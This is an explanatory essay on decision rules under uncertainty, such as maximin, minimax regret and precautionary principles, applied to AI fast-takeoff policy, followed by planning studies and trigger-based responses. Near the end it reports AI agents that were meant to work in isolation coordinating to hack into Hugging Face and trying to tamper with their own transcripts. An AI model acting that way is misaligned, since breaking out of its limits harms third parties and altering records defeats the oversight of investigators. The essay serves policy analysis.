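The table compares the rules using invented losses. Moderate preparation causes a small loss of its own and removes more than half the loss from a fast takeoff. Halting AI development causes a much larger loss and removes slightly more of the loss from a fast takeoff. Regret is how much more you lose than you would have with the best option for the future that occurs.

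| Option | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if takeoff is fast | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Moderate preparation | 2 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Halt | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald recommended for cases without known probabilities, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it selects the halt, whose worst loss is 35.

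The statistician L. J. Savage's minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If takeoff is fast, no preparation loses 65 more than a halt, and moderate preparation loses 10 more. If progress is slow, a halt loses 30 more than no preparation. The rule therefore selects moderate preparation, whose regret is never above 10.

Choosing a policy by expected value requires a probability, but not a precise one. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, no preparation has an expected loss of 100p, moderate preparation 2 + 43p and a halt 30 + 5p. Moderate preparation is better than no preparation if p is above about 3.5 per cent, and better than a halt if p is below about 74 per cent. So people who put the chance at 5 per cent and at 70 per cent should both choose moderate preparation, even if they think they disagree seriously. The sceptic who doubted that there would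 be enough chips for experiments, and thought only a fifth of explosions would be fast, would put p at about 0.5 per cent and do nothing.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also selects moderate preparation if the government's range is 0.1 to 70 per cent. Every option in the table does worse in a fast takeoff, so only the top of the range matters. If one more adviser joins and says 80 per cent, the rule selects a halt instead, no matter how many of the others say 1 per cent. If the range is 0 to 100 per cent, the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

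A simpler rule is to treat possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any of them. With two futures, one with a fast takeoff and one without, each gets 50 per cent, and preparation has the lowest expected loss. But you could also divide fast takeoffs into those that last days, months and years. Three of the four possibilities are then fast, so the chance of a fast takeoff rises to 75 per cent and a halt becomes the best choice. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and in this case whether it favours halting AI development depends on how the possibilities are divided.

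### What the answers depend on

Maximin ignores the losses a precaution causes in futures where it was not needed, as long as they are below the worst loss. Suppose a halt would lose 44 in a fast takeoff instead of 35. Maximin still selects the halt, although it loses 28 more than preparation if progress is slow and only 1 less if takeoff is fast. The halt would have the better expected value only if the chance of a fast takeoff were above about 97 per cent.

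Preparation does well in the table because it is assumed to work. If it reduced the loss from a fast takeoff only from 100 to 95, minimax regret would also select the halt. Preparation would then have the lowest expected loss only for probabilities between about 29 and 32 per cent, with doing nothing better below that range and halting better above it. The case for a moderate policy therefore depends on evidence that preparation is effective, as it did for the research programme with 10,000 workers.

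The table also treats an unprepared fast takeoff as only about three times as bad as an unnecessary halt. If a fast takeoff would mean extinction, that ratio may be far too low. Multiplying all the losses from a fast takeoff by 1,000 makes minimax regret select the halt, and makes expected value favour a halt at any probability above about 0.3 per cent. Someone who counts 10^52 future lives would multiply the losses by much more and favour a halt at much lower probabilities. Decision rules that do without agreed probabilities therefore do not protect against an argument that relies on enormous stakes.

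Another problem with minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose a permanent ban is added to the original table, with a loss of 60 if progress is slow and 5 if takeoff would have been fast. The lowest possible loss in the fast case falls from 35 to 5, so the largest regret for preparation rises from 10 to 40, while the largest regret for a halt stays at 30. Adding the ban therefore makes the government switch from preparation to a halt, even though it rejects the ban.

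Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage himself recognised. The rule can be undemocratic, because a view counts equally whether one person holds it or a thousand do. People can also change the result by lying about what they believe, and the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters. Lempert and colleagues instead look for options that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures and values, then search for futures in which those options would fail.

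### A threat nobody believes

Suppose a stranger tells the government that he will cause a loss of one million, on the table's scale, unless it pays him a bribe that costs 1. Under maximin, the government pays. If it refuses, its worst loss is at least a million, whatever it does about AI. If it pays and halts AI development, its worst loss is 36. Under minimax regret it also pays, since refusing could lead to a regret of nearly a million and paying adds at most 1 to its loss. Under expected value, it refuses if it thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is below one in a million.

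Pascal's mugger had to name a reward large enough to outweigh his victim's doubts. The stranger doesn't need a large number against a government that uses maximin, because maximin ignores how unlikely a threat is. A government that already faces a worst-case loss of 35 would pay 1 to avoid adding 2 to that loss, however absurd the threat.

The rule also fails if someone else makes the opposite threat. Suppose a second stranger threatens to cause a loss of one million if the government does pay. Both choices now have a worst loss of about a million, so under maximin, the government should refuse only because refusing saves the bribe. This is the rival gods objection again, but it applies here to finite threats because maximin doesn't depend on how likely each threat is.

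People who defend worst-case reasoning therefore limit it to credible threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose view Sunstein discusses, thinks a government should use maximin only when the outcomes it considers are realistic. He adapts three further conditions from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid them. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot. In the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems sensible to choose the second, since you give up only the chance of an extra $50.

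A halt to AI development probably doesn't meet these conditions. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and most people care about those gains. Moderate preparation fits the conditions better, at least if it is as cheap as in the table.

A rule that counts only credible threats still depends on probabilities because, as Sunstein observes, you can't dismiss an outcome as unrealistic without knowing something about how likely it is. But you don't need an exact figure. Good's argument includes a mechanism that people can model and test, which the stranger's and the mugger's stories lack.

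Decision-makers have to judge whether a threat is credible before they consider how bad the outcome would be. If the size of the harm could make a threat credible, the stranger in Pascal's mugging would only need to name a bigger number. Once a threat is credible, it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence if the possible harm is greater.

### Precautionary principles

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle, which says that governments may or should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it is real. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends a version for catastrophes, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of avoiding catastrophic losses, politicians may put off precautions that cost money now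 and bring benefits only in the distant future, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

Only the last of these is a reason to use a rule other than expected value. The other two are reasons to expect people to apply expected value badly and do too little. In the abstract of a later paper, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the worst-case rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he still finds it attractive in some cases where the probabilities are unknown.

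One of his objections is that a cautious society could run out of money. Suppose it faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and 20 dangers that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 per cent likely to happen. If it can afford to deal with only a few, maximin requires it to spend everything on the possible catastrophes. It could end up poor and unprotected against harms it had good reason to expect. The same problem arises for anyone who applies worst-case reasoning to AI, pandemics and nuclear war at the same time.

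Some precautionary principles also face formal objections. Martin Peterson proved that they conflict with other plausible requirements on rational choice. Defenders replied that his proofs don't apply when people lack probabilities or can't compare the values at stake, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the proofs to these cases.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes a simpler case for precaution. The worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that called narratives about existential risk from AI "fearmongering". Wrongly dismissing such a risk could be disastrous, so he thinks people who want to dismiss it need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it.

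Price compares AI to the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a risk limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

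He also considers the objection that this principle would let a mugger prohibit anything by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny anyway. I think this answer works against a mugger, who has no expertise, but less well against Szabo, whose complaint was that the experts' estimates rest on poor evidence.

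Price's principle is more convincing as a rule about what to investigate than about what to pay for. At odds of one in 10 million, the table's expected loss from an unprepared fast takeoff is 0.00001, while moderate preparation costs 2. A small research project might be worth the money at those odds, but a halt would not. A critic can therefore accept Price's low threshold for taking a risk seriously and still oppose an expensive policy.

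Deciding what is credible is hard when nobody can run the relevant experiment. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a method that involves, among other things, checking whether an argument is "tethered" to evidence. Direct measurements of the system can provide that link when uncertainty is low, but when it is very high, theoretical arguments may have to, and those need support of their own. The researchers tried the method on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and found that they could apply it. This gives a decision-maker something more specific to check than whether the book's argument sounds like science fiction, though it doesn't show that the argument is correct.

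### When delay is dangerous too

Precaution gives clear advice only if only one of the options is dangerous. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction, and so offers no guidance. Strictly applied to AI, it would forbid building a system that might kill everyone, but also forbid a delay that might prevent the discovery of treatments for fatal diseases.

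Suppose these lost treatments increase the loss from an unnecessary halt from 30 to 50. The halt's worst loss is now 50, against 45 for moderate preparation, so maximin switches to preparation. Or suppose a halt by one country lets a less careful rival develop dangerous AI first, so that the loss from a halt in a fast takeoff is 120 instead of 35. The worst loss from a halt is then greater than the worst loss from doing nothing. Supporters and opponents of a halt can both claim to be cautious because they have different worst cases in mind.

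Precautions, like the risks they address, can also cause irreversible harm. People can't undo extinction, but they also can't bring back patients who died waiting for a cure, and a country may not recover power it has lost to a rival. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, another defence of precaution, warns that regulation can cause such harm, and that removing the worst case sometimes creates much more serious problems. The likely size of those problems matters, since delaying one product's approval by a year is very different from permanently banning research.

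Looking only at best cases would be as one-sided as looking only at worst cases. Sunstein describes a new technology that might bring $2 billion in annual net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. If a society can easily bear a $10 million loss, it makes little sense to ban the technology, even if nobody knows the odds. But a society can't recover from extinction, so a chance of great benefits from AI doesn't by itself settle whether to allow it.

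A common compromise is to wait for better evidence. Research can turn uncertainty into measurable risk, and waiting avoids the burden of unnecessary rules. But Sunstein points out that delay has downsides too, and that the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes those downsides hard to calculate. In a fast takeoff, there might be no time to prepare once the evidence was clear. Waiting would then have the same result as no preparation, a loss of 100.

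### Not knowing whether an act helps

The rules so far require people to know roughly what each option would do in each future, and often they don't. In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways this can happen. In the first, you help someone cross the road and may delay a driver, which could change when he conceives a child and so who is born for centuries afterwards. You have no more reason to expect these changes to be bad than good, so you can ignore them. Greaves is more worried about the second, where you have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

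AI safety research may be such a case, because it can backfire. In the example of the 10,000 workers, a 60 per cent chance that the programme helps meant an expected 80 lives saved per worker. A 40 per cent chance would mean an expected 80 lives lost, so someone who can only place the chance between 40 and 60 per cent can't say whether joining would do good.

In an ordinary tie, where two jobs are exactly equally good, saving one more life in either would make it the better choice. Here, saving one more life only shifts the range to between 79 lives lost and 81 saved, which still includes both harm and benefit. If you prefer one act to another only when every probability in your range supports it, you have no preference between joining and staying out.

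Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the worker does get an answer. Only the worst end of the range counts, so she should stay out. But this assumes that staying out has exactly zero effect. If she would otherwise take a job whose long-run effects are just as unclear, she has to compare two worst cases that she may be unable to estimate.

One reply is that she should act on her best guess. If, after careful thought, she believes the programme is 51 per cent likely to help, it saves eight lives per worker in expectation, and she should join. Expected value reasoning normally works this way, and people often have to act on rough guesses. But if a different mood or example would have made her say 49 per cent, it is hard to see why those eight expected lives should much affect her decision.

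As another option, Greaves has suggested choosing work that aims directly at the long-run future, such as reducing the risk of extinction, because unintended effects are then less likely to overwhelm the intended one. This helps if we know which measures reduce the risk, but people often disagree about that for AI.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In 2025 the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the problem is worse, because we are also unaware of many possible outcomes. Some have never occurred to anyone, and we think of others only in broad terms, such as "AI takes over", which covers a vast number of different futures. He concludes that people who care impartially about all the consequences of their acts have no good reason to think one strategy is better overall than another.

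The table shows how this can happen. At a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, the expected loss is 14.9 with moderate preparation and 30 with none, a difference of 15.1. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the future fits neither column. The known futures then have a lower combined probability, which reduces preparation's advantage to about 13.6. The unforeseen cases could reverse the result if preparation could be more than about 136 worse than doing nothing in them. It is hard to say why the difference should stay below 136 in cases nobody has thought of.

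DiGiovanni doesn't accept the reply that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel, because not knowing which way the effects run is different from knowing that they balance. I think he is right, but his conclusion also depends on how wide the range has to be. Someone who thinks that preparing for a fast takeoff is usually good preparation for other surprises could reasonably put narrower limits on the harm it might do.

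Another reply is that people have handled surprises before. Governments that stockpiled vaccines or trained emergency workers have coped with events they didn't predict, which is some evidence that general preparation helps. DiGiovanni objects to this reasoning too, because success at local goals is little evidence of the total effect on the very long-run future. This track record is much better evidence for a government that wants to protect its citizens over the next few decades than for a donor trying to improve the next billion years.

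Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument doesn't support people who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging and would rather spend the money on malaria nets. Saving a child's life also affects who is born and what technologies people develop, so its total long-run effect is just as unclear. One proposal is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. A donor who did this would have a strong reason to buy malaria nets, because trials have measured how many children they save. She would have the same kind of reason to support AI safety work only if someone could show that it protects people within a period we can foresee.

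## What planning studies propose for a very fast takeoff

A government that can't agree on the odds of a fast takeoff can still ask what it would do if one began next month. Somebody would have to notice it, and an agency would have to take charge, with the legal power to make a company stop. Several groups have studied what governments should prepare now. Their proposals don't depend on tiny probabilities, but nobody has good evidence of how much they would help.

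### Testing a plan in many futures

Robust decision-making, which Lempert and colleagues helped develop, is a procedure for planning without agreed probabilities. Analysts describe many possible futures and test each option in all of them. They look for the futures in which an option fails, then revise the option and test it again.

Suppose a government plans to make AI companies report how much of their research AI does, and to pass a law limiting them if the figure gets too high. This works if progress is gradual and the companies report honestly. It fails if a company hides its figures, if the takeoff is over before the law passes, or if the leading company is abroad. Inspectors could catch hidden figures. Passing the law now, with powers that take effect only if the figure gets too high, could solve the timing problem, but limiting a foreign company needs an international agreement. The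 revised plan has weaknesses too, since a president could use the new powers against a company he dislikes, so the analysts test it again. This procedure is mainly a way to improve the list of options, whereas minimax regret selects from a fixed list.

Governments more often rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI, 0.38 per cent by 2100, averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is five times the minimum, but the two-year limit could still exclude the risk.

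Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, choose scenarios for variety instead. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they pick three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. One question for loss of control is whether AI has already been improving itself, so half of those combinations include self-improvement, however likely it is. They do this to avoid a lopsided list like the one American emergency planners once used, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

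The team then lists 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects, and a stricter one counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

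So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules, so a government could start on them before deciding how much risk to accept. But mobilising institutions, though often helpful, changed the course of the crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing AI systems in use.

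Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a government with only some of them may effectively have none. A government with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each capability right would have about a 28 per cent chance of getting all 12 right. This matters for the difference probability because adding one capability may achieve very little until the others are in place.

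These results depend on the judgement of a small team, often about things no government has ever tried. The method assigns no probabilities and counts every scenario equally, so the choice of scenarios affects the results much as probabilities would. If someone added the mugger's threat to the library of 28 scenarios, it would count as much as a cyberattack. The team avoids this by taking its kinds of crisis from published research, but doing so is itself a judgement about what is plausible. The team also acknowledges that its scenarios fit a world of rapid takeoff better than one of slow progress.

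### Options that keep their value

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their usefulness depends on when advanced AI arrives. Whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments would benefit from technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives later.

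The planning studies acknowledge that early preparation has significant drawbacks. It uses money that could address present problems, and badly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups or hamper defensive uses of AI. The studies also warn that pointing to catastrophic risks can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending", which is close to Matthews's objection.

However, some options that look useful on any timeline would not be ready on the shortest ones. The leaders of some AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, but new unemployment insurance or retraining programmes can take years to legislate and administer. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to what they can do quickly. The chance of a takeoff in three years is no reason to build an institution that takes six, so its backers have to justify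 it only by the chance of a later takeoff.

### The case for preparing before an explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI is more likely than not to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The number of chips available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which a chip runs AI of a given level grows about tenfold a year. Together these trends would increase AI research labour 25-fold a year, while human research labour grows by about 4 per cent. In their model, total research effort must grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. Once AI research labour matches human research labour, they expect it to grow ten-million-fold in ten years, even in a conservative scenario.

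That scenario includes no software intelligence explosion. They put the chance of an accelerating software feedback loop at roughly even, but their case for preparation does not require one. It depends more on whether AI can match human researchers and whether thinking can replace a lot of slow laboratory work. They allow for delays from physical experiments, though the size of the allowance is a guess.

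"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why speed matters by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People think no faster than they did, but they have a tenth of the time to make the same decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the objection that superintelligent AI can solve these problems for us if it is safe, and that the other preparations won't matter if it isn't. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. But some problems arise before AI can solve them, such as a small group using less advanced AI to seize power. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and better AI may not shorten that by much.

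Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources superintelligence makes available over a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign. This is a good reason to negotiate early. But the winner would also have to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard.

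### What more than 20 researchers proposed in September 2026

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious case about the explosion itself. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Greaves, who wrote "Cluelessness". They rely on the evidence that AI already does much of the work at leading companies and on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

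They calculate from the averages of these estimates that, after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The calculation ignores any shortage of chips or data. It also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

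They acknowledge that in two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. They also report mixed evidence on chips and no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold progress back. AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does in general, which would give society more time.

They have three priorities for governments:

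- **Finding out what is happening.** Companies would report standard measures of research automation, and outsiders could test AI systems before companies use them internally.
- **Being able to control the pace.** Governments would prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, check compliance with international agreements and limit how far capabilities rise in a given period.
- **Preparing to adapt.** This includes emergency plans, defences against misuse and legal safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power.

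They acknowledge that governments could abuse some of these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favourite.

Neither paper relies on a tiny probability of an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the probability of the feedback loop near 50 per cent. Chan and colleagues give no probability of an explosion, and repeatedly say that the high stakes justify attention. A critic could fairly ask for the missing number, as the commenter did under Yudkowsky's 2009 post. But Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r favour an explosion, which suggests they don't think the odds are as low as one in a million.

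A bigger gap is that neither paper estimates the difference probability, which is how much its proposals would reduce the risk. This matters less for cheap measures. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $100 million reporting system would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 6.5 million, even counting only American lives. Justifying a long halt to AI research would take much stronger evidence.

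### The case for resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to give no weight to estimates of existential risk, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should instead try to reduce uncertainty and deal with catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Only one of their four kinds of resilience measure assumes that AI stays under human control, according to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The others protect institutions, build the skills needed for defence, or help however AI develops.

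*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets out the case against stronger measures. A government needs a better justification when it acts on harms it only anticipates, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them or bypasses normal lawmaking. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. Controls would therefore have to keep getting stricter. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

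To defend against cyberattacks, planning studies recommend using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report them. To defend against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

| Measure | People planning for an explosion | Narayanan and Kapoor |
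|---|---|---|
| Transparency and outside audits | In favour; Chan and colleagues suggest legal requirements | In favour |
| Research to reduce uncertainty | In favour | In favour, as a main goal of policy |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | In favour | In favour, as the main protection |
| Testing before release | MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making it mandatory | Open to voluntary testing that gives defenders time |
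| Powers to slow or pause AI development | Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them | Against drastic intervention and licensing of models |
| International limits | In favour of preparing agreements and ways to check them | Doubtful that anyone could stop dangerous capabilities spreading |

The first three measures could go ahead without settling the argument about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that American governments have done little about them, partly because resilience requires many agencies to work together. Coordination also ranked near the top in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues.

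Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about resilience mainly concerns people who misuse AI, and it is weaker for a fast takeoff. A three-month gap between private and public models is small now. If progress became ten times as fast and the gap stayed at three months, it would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. Defenders who relied on public tools would be far behind whoever controlled the best private model. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, disputes the further claim that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy. But these replies assume that AI will improve very quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

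### Acting when a trigger is met

One possible compromise is to agree now on what to do if something specific happens. AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments" of this kind, in which they commit to a safety measure if a model gains a dangerous capability. A sceptic who thinks the condition will never be met loses little by agreeing.

In the earlier table of invented losses, if progress is slow, halting AI development has a loss of 30 and moderate preparation has a loss of 2. Suppose development halts only after a trigger, which has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if progress is slow. The expected loss from an unnecessary halt then falls from 30 to 1.5. If takeoff is fast and the trigger works 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 48, close to the 45 for moderate preparation. If it works only half the time, the expected loss is 67.5. A trigger therefore greatly reduces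 the expected loss from halting unnecessarily, but it must be reliable to give much protection against a fast takeoff.

The first difficulty is choosing the trigger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dating the start of an explosion from when AI has automated 50 per cent of machine learning researchers' labour. Sarma and colleagues would reassess long-timeline plans if AI substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. According to Anthropic's index for August 2026, AI was already well past the 50 per cent mark if "automated" means that AI does large parts of the work, some way short of it if it means that AI leads the work, and nowhere near it if it means that no people are involved.

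Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against treating such measures as trip wires that automatically set off a response. They note that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them dramatically changed policy on its own. But the response will take longer if officials have to debate what a milestone means after AI reaches it.

A trigger works only if detection and response together take less time than the takeoff. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' model can serve as the length of the takeoff. In that model, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast after four and a half months, and 1.7 times as fast after eight. A measurement as rough as METR's at Anthropic could easily miss this early acceleration.

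Suppose, for illustration, that a government takes eight months to become confident that an explosion has begun and another 12 to pass a law. The law takes effect in month 20, three months after progress reached ten times its starting speed. If the government already had the necessary powers and could use them within two months, it would act in month 10, when progress was a little over twice its starting speed. The ten-month difference matters because most of the acceleration comes late. In the model, progress takes about a year to triple in speed, but only about five more months to pass ten times its starting speed.

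An earlier signal would also help. If AI did half of the research a year before doing all of it, a government that took three months to confirm this and another 12 to pass a law would be ready three months into the takeoff. But if the takeoff lasted two months, even a government that needed only three months to detect the takeoff and two to respond would be too late. Against a takeoff of days or weeks, only measures already in force could help, such as running the most capable systems on isolated networks.

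Detection could also take longer than expected because the AI systems being monitored may interfere with it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which investigators would need.

The promised response may not happen either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies set different thresholds, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a company has crossed one, and that competition discourages restraint. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on what its rivals verifiably do. A law could bind all the companies in one country, but not those abroad.

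Nobody has tried any of these plans in a real intelligence explosion, so the detection and response times are guesses, as are most of the ratings of what would work. Governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Chan and colleagues recommend war games, and an unannounced drill could show whether an agency takes two days or two months to order a data centre to stop a particular job. Governments still wouldn't know whether the order would be enough to contain an AI system more capable than any people have dealt with.
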